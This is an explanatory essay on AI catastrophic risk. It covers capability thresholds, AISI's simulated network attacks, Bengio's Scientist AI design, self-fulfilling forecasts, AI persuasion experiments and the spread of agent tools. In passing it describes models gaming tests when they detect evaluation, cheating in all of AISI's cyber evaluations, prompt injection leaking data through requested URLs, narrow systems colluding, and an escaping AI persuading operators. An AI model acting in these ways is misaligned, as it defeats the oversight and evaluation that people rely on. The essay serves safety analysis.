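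An AI system's goals, like a government's intentions, are hard to verify and can change. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good goals if the system can tell it is being tested, because a system with dangerous goals loses nothing by waiting. A more informative test would offer what looks like a real chance to misbehave, so that a system with dangerous goals would have to give something up to pass. A model's parameters stay fixed until someone trains it further, which makes it more stable than a government, but a user can give it a new goal in a prompt within seconds.

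### Capability thresholds for AI models

In 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed that developers evaluate AI models for both capability and intent. Dangerous-capability evaluations would test whether a model could cause extreme harm, for instance through cyber attacks or manipulation, and alignment evaluations would test whether it was inclined to do so. As a rule of thumb, the group suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, supposing it were misused or misaligned. This is close to the realists' advice, because it begins with capability and assumes the worst about intent. Evidence about alignment matters at the next step, when the developer wants to deploy a model classed as highly dangerous.

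AI companies have focused on capability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies generally include tests of particular capabilities. The companies' shared areas of concern are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber attacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Chin treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, the safety engineering term for a potential source of harm, because the same biological knowledge can be used for medical research or for a weapon.

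It makes sense to set misuse thresholds on capability. Chin classes weapons risks as intentional but assigns the intention to humans, and a developer with many users can expect some of them to have bad intentions. If a model has ten million users and one in a million wants to build a biological weapon, about ten users do. Intent is then close to certain, so developers can control only the model's capability and the users' opportunities.

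This reasoning doesn't extend to loss of control, where the harmful aim would have to be the system's own. A developer could in principle keep the system from having that aim, so evidence about its goals should count for more. A threshold based only on capability applies equally to a goal-free predictor and an equally skilled scheming agent, although if Bengio and colleagues are right, only the agent could escape human control.

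Capability thresholds also become less informative as models improve. Once every new model exceeds them, they don't help distinguish a developer's safer models from its more dangerous ones. The developer then has to justify deployment by pointing to the model's goals, to restrictions on what it and its users can do, or both.

### Where the analogy fails

A government can't directly change what a rival's leaders want, but an AI developer designs and trains the system it worries about. Removing intent is therefore more realistic for AI than for states, which is probably the best reason to take the Scientist AI proposal seriously despite the disappointing history of threat formulas. However, training can also change how a system behaves under evaluation, so a model trained until it passes an alignment test may have lost the bad goal or may only have learned to pass the test.

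Developers can also read every parameter of a model and run it on as many inputs as they like, while no government can examine a foreign cabinet this closely. Such access weakens the realist claim that intentions are unobservable, but only as far as researchers can interpret what they find, because a model's parameters don't by themselves reveal its goals.

Because a model can be copied, evaluators can also restart it from exactly the same state and change one detail at a time, which historians can't do with the crisis of summer 1914. Anyone with the parameters and enough computing power can quickly make thousands of copies, whereas a state would need years to expand its army comparably.

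The classic formula also assumes one actor who has both the capability and the intent. In misuse, a person has the intent and an AI system provides capability, so evaluating only the person or only the system can miss the danger. The same system may be harmless with one user and dangerous with another. Companies can check customers' identities and detect and disrupt malicious use, as Chin recommends for intentional harms. For harms that come from the AI system itself, his suggestions include developing non-agentic AI.

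Some AI risks have no adversary, so an estimate of intent does not help in assessing them. Chin avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies that someone is making the threat. Besides the weapons, cyber and sudden loss-of-control risks that companies usually test for, he considers gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Harm may also come from a system failing at its task, or from small faults that interact in a tightly connected system such as a global supply chain.

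## Intelligence: how much capability a catastrophe needs

Bengio and colleagues don't say how much intelligence a catastrophe would take. Bengio comes closest in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written soon after GPT-4 appeared. He calls an AI system superhuman if it outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. A superhuman system is "superdangerous" if it would seriously threaten humanity once it had goals that would be catastrophic if achieved. He says the skills that would make it so include strategic reasoning, persuasion, research into new technologies, and hacking.

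A system can be superdangerous in this sense without having any goals, and a very capable Scientist AI would probably qualify.

Bengio thinks a system could become a major threat without being completely general or better than humans at every task. One that had mastered language but couldn't control a robot could still pay people to act for it. He expects organised criminals would do well-paid jobs without knowing an AI was paying them. But he thinks greater intelligence across more domains increases the risk.

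### Narrow skills and general ability

A system that escapes human control has to stay out of control while people try to stop it, and this probably takes more than one skill. A system that can hack could gain access to computers, but it would also have to anticipate how the owners would respond once they noticed. A persuasive system could get people to work for it, but it would need to know what to ask them to do. A program that designs proteins needs someone to make them. Strategic ability would let a system combine the other skills and adapt when a plan fails, though it achieves little without at least one of them.

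A catastrophe through misuse requires less capability than one through loss of control, because a person can supply the strategy. A program that knew only how to design dangerous biological agents could help an expert kill many people, but it could not escape human control.

Narrow skills often come with general ability. General-purpose language models now do best in hacking tests. Developers can try to leave a dangerous skill out by removing the relevant material from the training data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined this method in October 2026 for protein models whose parameters anyone can download. It found the method effective and selective, but the effects may not last if someone trains the model further.

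### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's tests of hacking are among the most detailed measurements of a dangerous capability. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, estimated would take human experts 20 hours. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An attempt of that length with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

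In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. In May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in development. In July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Attempts completed | Average steps out of 32 |
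|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | – |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

CAISI (2026) reported that by July, four closed-weight models, whose parameters only their developers hold, had completed the attack. The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts.

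Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with about 31% to 83%, so the difference between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints could be partly luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never done.

"The Last Ones" is easier than a real attack on a well-defended company because nobody defends the network, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route for it to find. In April, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

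AISI then built harder simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers one with stronger security and no planted attack route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

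These results are too consistent to be luck, but the test differed from an attack on a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that the network had automated protection but no person or AI system responding to the attack. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, and a configuration error let the models start further inside it than AISI intended.

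The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' skill, since a larger budget or better software around the model could improve the results. It is less clearly right for their chance of breaking into a real company, because the test was made easier by the head start and the absence of defenders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

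The evaluators gave the models a goal and access to the network, so these tests measure capability with the other two conditions already in place. They don't show whether a model would choose to attack, and taking over one company's network is far from a catastrophe. The results do suggest that such systems are no longer limited by their ability to carry out long technical attacks. None of the tests measures whether a model could keep control for weeks while people tried to take it back.

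### Capability relative to defenders

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the defence as well as the attacker. Bengio includes defence in a poll that he designed for AI and policy experts. It asks for four probabilities, assuming that society makes no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, we know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone instructs such a system to do something catastrophic.
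- C: given A, someone's instructions make such a system autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences protect us.

The approximate risk of catastrophe is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

Suppose P(A) is 0.8, P(B) and P(C) are 0.5, and P(D) is 0.9. The risk is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1, or 6%. If P(D) falls to 0.6, the risk rises to 24%, even though the AI systems are no more capable.

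P(D) refers to existing defences, but by the time anyone can build a superhuman system, defenders may have AI systems of similar ability. This common objection to arguments about rogue AI has some merit. AISI, for example, spent two weeks using frontier models to look for security mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and reports that its staff found and fixed several real ones.

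Bengio answers that defenders may not have comparable systems in time. He worries most that somebody could find a better algorithm, scale it up and get a system far more intelligent than any other. Defenders would also need AI systems they could trust, and he doubts that researchers know how to build them. His answer is strongest if progress comes in sudden jumps. By contrast, if several developers stay within a few months of each other, a single rogue system would face others nearly as capable.

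Attackers and defenders with equal tools may still not be evenly matched. A guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI argues that if both sides can find software weaknesses equally well, the advantage moves to areas where people still add something, such as insider threats. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that AI will not automatically strengthen defenders, who have to organise themselves to use it.

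AISI found in July that the best models anyone can download lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This lag gives defenders with access to the closed models some time to repair their systems before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

All this makes it hard to set a fixed capability threshold. If regulators set the threshold for a dangerous model at breaking into 20% of company networks, a model might meet it in 2026 but manage only 5% in 2028, after companies have spent two years fixing the weaknesses it finds. A company that stops updating its software, however, becomes easier to attack even if no model improves. The machines in AISI's Zero Energy test had security updates only from before September 2026, so the models' success there may not carry over to machines with later updates.

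The level of capability needed for a catastrophe is probably more stable in biology than in computing. Companies can sometimes repair software within hours, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

A threshold also needs a test that models don't outgrow. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it on the first run. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model reached its result before comparing that result with a threshold.

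### Narrow agents

If a catastrophe requires some level of capability, developers could try to build agents that stay below it. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting an agent's knowledge to one domain, limiting what it can do, and keeping its planning horizon short. Limiting its actions restricts affordances, while the other two measures limit intelligence.

An agent that schedules trains and knows about nothing else has a goal, and its decisions affect the world. But it has no concept of the engineer who can switch it off, so it can't plan to deceive her. It could still learn by trial and error to avoid situations that usually end in a shutdown, if its training rewarded that. This habit would be a nuisance, but it would probably fail when the engineer tried something new.

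Narrowness offers less protection when the agent's own domain is dangerous. An agent that knew only about computer security could still do a great deal of damage. Narrowness can also be temporary, since a developer may retrain the agent or connect it to a more general model.

Similarly, an agent's short planning horizon is a safeguard only if nothing outside the agent maintains a longer plan. An agent that can plan only one day ahead could still contribute to a year-long project if a scaffold stored its results every evening and gave it the next task in the morning.

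Bengio and colleagues also worry that several narrow systems could collude. A hacking system, a persuasive system and a planning system might each be harmless when evaluators test them alone, yet together have the skills a takeover needs. To collude, they would need a way to communicate and goals that gave them a reason to cooperate. Cutting off communication gets harder as the number of systems grows, because ten systems have 45 possible pairs and 100 systems have 4,950. A person could also connect them deliberately, without any collusion.

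A catastrophe caused by colluding AI systems still requires intelligence, but the group as a whole can have it even when no single system does. An evaluator who tests each system separately may therefore miss the danger.

### Large affordances with little intelligence

A simple machine connected to very powerful weapons is a harder test of the claim. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the reports. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, and reported the warning as a false alarm. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had passed it on as genuine, since other people would still have had to decide whether to retaliate.

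The Soviet warning system could only alert people. If engineers had connected it directly to the missiles, and it had given one false alarm every ten years on average, the chance of an accidental launch within 40 years would have been about 98%. An officer who recognised 99% of false alarms would have reduced that chance to about 4%. A machine with hardly any intelligence, and no goal in Bengio's sense, could therefore start a nuclear war.

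One reply is that a war started by an automatic launcher would be an accident, whereas Bengio and colleagues are concerned with systems that pursue their own goals against human resistance. Their argument starts from the reasons a system would have to avoid shutdown, so the example falls outside their claim. The reply works, but it makes the claim narrower than it sounds. If loss of control means only that people can't stop a system in time, an automatic launcher with no intelligence would qualify.

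The case also shows the limits of Bengio's argument that mistakes would lack the coordination needed to get rid of humanity, because military planners would have supplied the coordination in advance by building thousands of warheads and choosing their targets. Bengio remarks in the FAQ that a virus, "the least intelligent entity", could destroy humanity. He is arguing that an AI system needn't be better than people at everything, but taken literally, the remark means that a catastrophe doesn't require intelligence. A virus does its damage by copying itself, which simple computer programs can also do.

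Limiting intelligence could even increase the danger from a machine like the 1983 warning system, because a more capable detector might have distinguished reflected sunlight from a missile launch. Keeping the detector disconnected from the missiles would prevent an automatic launch regardless of its accuracy.

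## Affordances: what counts as a means of acting

Disconnecting a warning system from the missiles removes one of the system's affordances. The psychologist James Gibson coined the term for what an environment offers an animal, whether useful or harmful. An adult can sit on a ledge at their knee height, but a toddler can't, so an affordance depends on both the animal and its surroundings. Gibson thought an affordance exists whether or not the animal notices it.

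Both ideas apply to AI systems. A text channel to a human operator lets a system that can write English ask for things, but it is no use to a chess program. An unguarded network connection is an affordance even if the current model has never used it, and a more capable successor may find it. A list of a system's affordances should therefore cover everything its surroundings allow it to do, including things it hasn't yet done.

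Auditors of AI systems need a similar distinction. Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research separate a model's own abilities from what its setting lets it do. A model that can write a working program can't run it from a plain chat window, but it can if a developer connects it to a terminal, which is now common. It might also get a user to run the program for it. An auditor who tests the model only in the chat window will underestimate what it could do elsewhere.

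Bengio and colleagues define affordances by a system's capacity to change the world, but they explain Scientist AI's minimal affordances by saying that it lacks "degrees of freedom" in choosing its output. Having effects and having a choice of outputs are different properties, and a system needs both to steer the world. A hospital thermometer has effects, because doctors treat patients according to its reading, but it has no choice about the reading. A program that writes random poems to a file nobody opens has many possible outputs but no effects.

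### Answering questions as a way of acting

Most people with locked-in syndrome, the paper's example of zero affordances, can still blink or move their eyes, so their affordances are not quite zero. After a stroke, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid while a helper recited the alphabet. This yes-or-no signal was enough because someone was watching and wrote down the result.

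A system that only answers questions still acts through other people. If a doctor asks it which drug to prescribe, the answer affects the patient even though the system can't operate equipment. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a system can count as an agent interacting indirectly with the world, and that this would be a concern if it had goals in the world.

### A bank run with two correct forecasts

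Sometimes a forecast changes the event it describes, which researchers call performative prediction. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig traces the debate about it to 1928, when it was part of an argument over whether anyone can predict social events at all. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still be correct after people have reacted to it. But there may be more than one correct forecast.

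A bank lends out most of the money that people deposit, so it can't repay everyone at once. If depositors expect others to withdraw their money, they have good reason to withdraw theirs first, and the resulting run can destroy a healthy bank. Suppose that all the depositors read a trusted AI system's forecast and react as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication |
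|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |

Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% are all correct once published, but the 50% forecast is unstable. If the system publishes 45%, the actual chance is 42.5% (assuming a straight line between the rows). If it corrects its forecast to 42.5%, the chance falls again, to about 39%, and further corrections bring it down towards 10%. Starting from 55%, the same procedure leads up to 90%.

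Now suppose there are 100 such banks. If the system publishes 10% for each, about 10 will suffer runs, and if it publishes 90%, about 90 will. Its forecasts are equally well calibrated in both cases, so checking their accuracy would not reveal that the system's choice of forecast determined whether about 80 of the banks suffered runs.

Training for accuracy can make this worse. One common score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for no run), so lower scores are better. Self-fulfilling forecasts of 10% and 90% both average 0.09. If the higher forecast were 95% instead, it would average about 0.05, and training that rewarded the system for its accuracy after publication would favour the forecast that causes runs, even though nobody had given the system a goal concerning banks. Bengio and colleagues point out more generally that a system maximising the long-term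 accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable.

### One correct probability per query

Their first remedy, a training objective that gives each query a single correct probability, works only if the query fully describes the situation. A run is 10% likely if the system publishes 10%, and 90% likely if it publishes 90%. A query that specifies the published forecast therefore has one correct answer, but that answer doesn't determine which forecast to publish.

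*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* deals with this by separating prediction from publication. The predictor treats a published forecast as an intervention, predicting what would happen if someone set the published figure to a particular value. A scaffold outside the predictor then searches for a figure that would still be correct after publication. If there are several, it chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the safest one. For the bank, that rule would select 10%.

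Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Suppose the government guarantees all deposits if the published chance is above 50%, which cuts the actual chance to 5%, and otherwise the actual chance is 60%. The scaffold would then publish roughly 50%, the figure with the smallest error, although the actual chance would be 60%.

The design moves the choice from a neural network, where it would be hard to detect, into code that people can read. This is clearly better when everyone agrees which outcome is better, as with the bank. It helps less with an election forecast that would be correct at either 45% or 55%. Neither figure is obviously safer, and whoever wrote the rule would be influencing the election.

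Heitzig proposes reporting a range instead, calculated by a fixed rule so the system has nothing to choose. Suppose the chance of a run is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast. Under one version of his rule, the system reports 10% to 20%, because repeated corrections that start at 20% end at 10%. Under another, which includes every self-fulfilling forecast, it reports 10% to 90%, a range of little use to depositors. Someone still has to choose between the versions, but can do so in advance, without knowing which banks the system will assess.

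### Questions about a world where nobody reads the answer

Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking how likely an event would be if the answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted it immediately. For the bank, this question has only one answer, 20%. The system can't use a self-fulfilling forecast to cause a run, because the question excludes the forecast's effects.

Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because the person asking will read it. In the bank example, publishing 20% lowers the actual chance to 15%, so the forecast is five points too high. Underestimating the risk could be more serious. If another bank had a 60% chance of a run without any forecast and its depositors reacted in the same way, publishing 60% would raise the chance to 65%.

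Both points can be true. The design leaves the system no choice through which to pursue a hidden goal, but an honest answer can still do harm, so the system still needs its guardrail. In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases the answer with the odds if it stays silent. Releasing a 90% forecast would raise the odds of a run from 1:4 to 9:1, a 36-fold increase, so a guardrail with a reasonable threshold would block it.

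Withholding a forecast can also have effects. If depositors know that the system withholds dangerous forecasts, they may take a missing forecast as a warning and withdraw their money. Withholding some harmless forecasts as well would make a missing forecast less informative, but it would also make the system less useful.

### Queries with contradictory premises

Some questions have no correct probability. The probability of an outcome Y given a premise X is

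P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) / P(X).

If X is impossible, both numbers on the right are zero and the ratio is undefined. For example, someone might ask how likely a run is at a bank that has both ten branches and none. Training can't penalise any answer to this, so a hidden goal could determine the answer without increasing the training error. Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail detect and reject such queries.

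Questions about a world without the system can have the same problem. If a query supposes that nobody built the system, but the training data contain news reports about it, the premise contradicts the data. A safer query would suppose only that nobody reads this answer.

Very unlikely premises are also risky, because small errors can change the ratio greatly. Suppose X has a probability of one in a billion, and X and Y together have a tenth of that, so the correct answer is 10%. If the system overestimates the joint probability by 0.8 in a billion, its answer becomes 90%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail could also reject queries whose premise is less likely than some small threshold, especially if harm could result.

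Choosing the cutoff would be difficult. A premise with 30 independent details, each with a 50% chance of being true, has a probability of about one in a billion even if nothing about it is strange. A strict cutoff would reject many ordinary, detailed questions, while a loose one would let through the queries it should stop.

### What remains when training is approximate

All this assumes a network that has reached the optimum of its training objective, which real networks can only approach. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio divides the resulting errors into three kinds. A network may treat an implausible theory as plausible, give slightly wrong probabilities to the right theories, or miss a plausible theory altogether. He considers missed theories the most dangerous because they could make the system confidently wrong about harm. They are also hard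 to find, since a network almost never generates a theory to which it gives a tiny probability.

Bengio and colleagues compare this search to a person with poor sight trying to find every mountain in the world using only an altimeter. They would give the system all existing scientific theories to consider, which protects against missing what humans already know, but the system could still miss ideas nobody has thought of. To handle slightly wrong probabilities, they propose estimating the error and making the guardrail more cautious when the error is large.

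How much a small error matters depends on the situation. Suppose the bank's chance of a run without a forecast is 48%, and the network's answer could be up to five points off without anyone noticing, so anywhere from 43% to 53%. If the system keeps correcting its published figure as depositors react, an initial 43% leads to 10% and an initial 53% leads to 90%. The same error would make little difference to a bank whose chance of a run was 15%.

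In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the argument for tolerating such errors is that serious harm would usually require many of them to fit together. The authors prove an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

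The paper proves the inequality but argues only informally that both factors are small. That argument relies on consequence invariance. Because training ignores the effects of predictions, it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. The argument covers only harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction. It would apply to a long campaign of deception, but not to one slightly wrong forecast that sets off a run on a fragile bank.

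### How much text alone can do

A system that writes freely can choose among far more outputs than one that only gives a probability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive such a system can be in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. The researchers published their analysis plans in advance.

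In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and then rated it again. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including, in most groups, prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. Some later returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

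The table shows how much further each group of humans moved people's opinions than a chat about a neutral topic did, and how much further the AI models moved them than the humans did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
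| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

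The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it only matched the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to their sense that their partner had made things up.

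These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. But an AI system trying to escape control might need to persuade someone only briefly. If it asked ten operators for access and each had a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree would be about 40%.

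The experiments don't show how likely an operator is to agree. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policies or a charity, and agreeing with a policy is very different from breaking a security rule. An operator trained to expect manipulation would probably be harder to persuade. The results do show that text alone can change what some people think and do, and that the amount of text matters.

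This supports limiting a system to probabilities. A probability given to the nearest percentage point has only 101 possible values, while there are astronomically many possible 294-word replies. But users will often want reasons, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a component called the Explainer, which proposes relevant statements for the predictor to assess. The system can show users these statements with its answer.

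A question may have one correct probability but many accurate explanations. An explanation of the bank's position could mention its falling profits, its large reserves or both, and each choice would affect depositors differently. The design penalises explanations whose probabilities don't fit together, which should catch many false ones. It is less clear whether this would catch a true explanation that omits an important fact.

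### Whether a useful system can have zero affordances

If having affordances means having effects, every useful system has some. A weather forecast is useless to a farmer who would plant wheat regardless. Advice on medicine or security is likewise useful only if someone might act differently because of it.

If having affordances means having a choice of outputs, a system could in principle have none. A pocket calculator comes close, since each sum has one correct answer and the calculator almost always gives it. A trained network can also come close when it answers precise questions about probabilities. It has more choice when it also explains its answers, or when several different forecasts would each be correct if published.

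Between these extremes, the number of possible outputs matters less than how the recipient responds to them. An AI system that sends mathematical proofs to an automatic checker can produce many different outputs, but the checker responds only to whether a proof is valid. A government minister reading an AI system's advice may also respond to its tone, its emphasis and what it leaves out.

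## How language models gained the means to act, 2023–2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only write text, so it could affect the world only through the people who read its answers. Language models still mostly produce text, but other software now executes some of that text as commands. Developers can therefore give a model new affordances by connecting it to another program, although they also train models to use these connections well.

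### Plugins, Auto-GPT and function calling

OpenAI took the first big step on 23 March 2023, when it announced in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that it was connecting ChatGPT to outside services. These included Expedia for travel, Instacart for groceries and Zapier, which links to many other applications. OpenAI also added a web browser and an interpreter that ran code the model had written.

OpenAI put several checks on its plugins. Users chose which ones to switch on, and the model was supposed to act only when a user explicitly asked. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, so it could look up a train fare but not buy a ticket. The interpreter ran in a sandbox without internet access, which made it less useful, but OpenAI thought this was the right initial tradeoff. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions.

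Even a tool that only reads can weaken human control. A web page may contain text written to look like an instruction, and the model may follow it as if the user had typed it, which security researchers call prompt injection. The model may then give the user a bad answer. Even if it can only fetch pages, it may also leak private data, because the web address it requests can carry the data to the attacker's site. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting its browser to fetching pages reduced some risks but did not eliminate them. A model that can also send email gives the attacker another way to get the data out.

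A week after the plugins, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop. The user typed a goal, and the program asked the model for the next step, carried it out, and fed the result back to the model. This is close to the misuse that Bengio and colleagues later described, in which someone turns a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve every command, but a "continuous mode" switched the approvals off. Auto-GPT often got stuck or repeated the same steps, so it was limited mostly by the model's ability.

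In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling. Developers could describe functions in their own programs to a model, such as a function that sends an invoice, and the model would reply with the name of a function and the details to fill in. The developer's program then controlled whether the function ran. OpenAI recommended asking users to confirm actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, but left that choice to each developer.

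### Agents that operate a computer

Over the next two years Anthropic and OpenAI gave models more general ways to act.

| Date | Step | New action | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Claude could look at a screen, move the cursor, click and type | Anthropic advised developers to isolate the computer and have people confirm important steps |
| November 2024 | Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard | A model could use any compatible tool without a custom-built connection | Left to the application running the model |
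| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | A model could fill in web forms and order goods | Users entered their own passwords and confirmed purchases |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | A model could search and read the web for up to half an hour and write a report | Users didn't approve individual searches |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One system could browse, do research and run commands | Users approved sensitive steps such as checkout |

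Computer use was a bigger change than the table suggests. A plugin existed only if a company had built it, so the company could decide what a model was allowed to do with its service. A model that operates a computer through its screen can use almost any program a person can, whether or not the program's owner agrees.

OpenAI's 2023 browser identified itself to websites and obeyed robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. By the end of 2025, agents acting for a user often ignored such files. Six of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. ChatGPT agent, by contrast, signs its requests so that websites can verify where they came from.

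### Thirty agents at the end of 2025

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate agents and kept 30 general-purpose products that could change things outside the conversation and reliably use tools at least three times without help. They recorded 45 pieces of information about each from public documents and, where possible, from accounts and demonstrations. They didn't test how the agents behaved, so a missing entry means only that they found no published information. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four agents.

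The autonomy scale ran from 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to 5, where the user only watches. Ordinary chat assistants scored between 1 and 3, and browser agents scored 4 or 5. Business platforms scored low while an employee was designing an agent, but often between 3 and 5 once the agent was running, because an incoming email or a change in a database could start it without anyone involved. For example, HubSpot's platform required approval for actions by default, but agents that started automatically could run without it.

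A single product can also cover much of the scale. A request typed into ChatGPT may produce an answer or a series of actions on websites, and Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not anticipate which.

Thirteen months after Anthropic released MCP, 20 of the 30 agents supported it. Twenty documented a way for users to pause or stop the agent, while four that ran autonomously documented none. Only nine documented sandboxing. No public information was available about outside testing of 23 agents, and companies had published no results from internal safety tests of 25. Some of these companies may do more than they publish, but customers and regulators cannot tell which from public information.

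### How long agents run, and who is watching

The Index covers what products allow but not how people use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports usage data from two sources. One is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by agents that other companies built on its models. Anthropic could see each of these calls and its context but couldn't link them into sessions.

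Half of Claude Code's unattended runs lasted less than about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. But the 99.9th-percentile length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell slightly. The growth did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models were only part of the cause, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

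People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience with it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening. This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that anyone was watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

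Among the agents built by other companies, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes would also be harder for an observer to spot. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% (about 8,000 calls in the sample) appeared irreversible.

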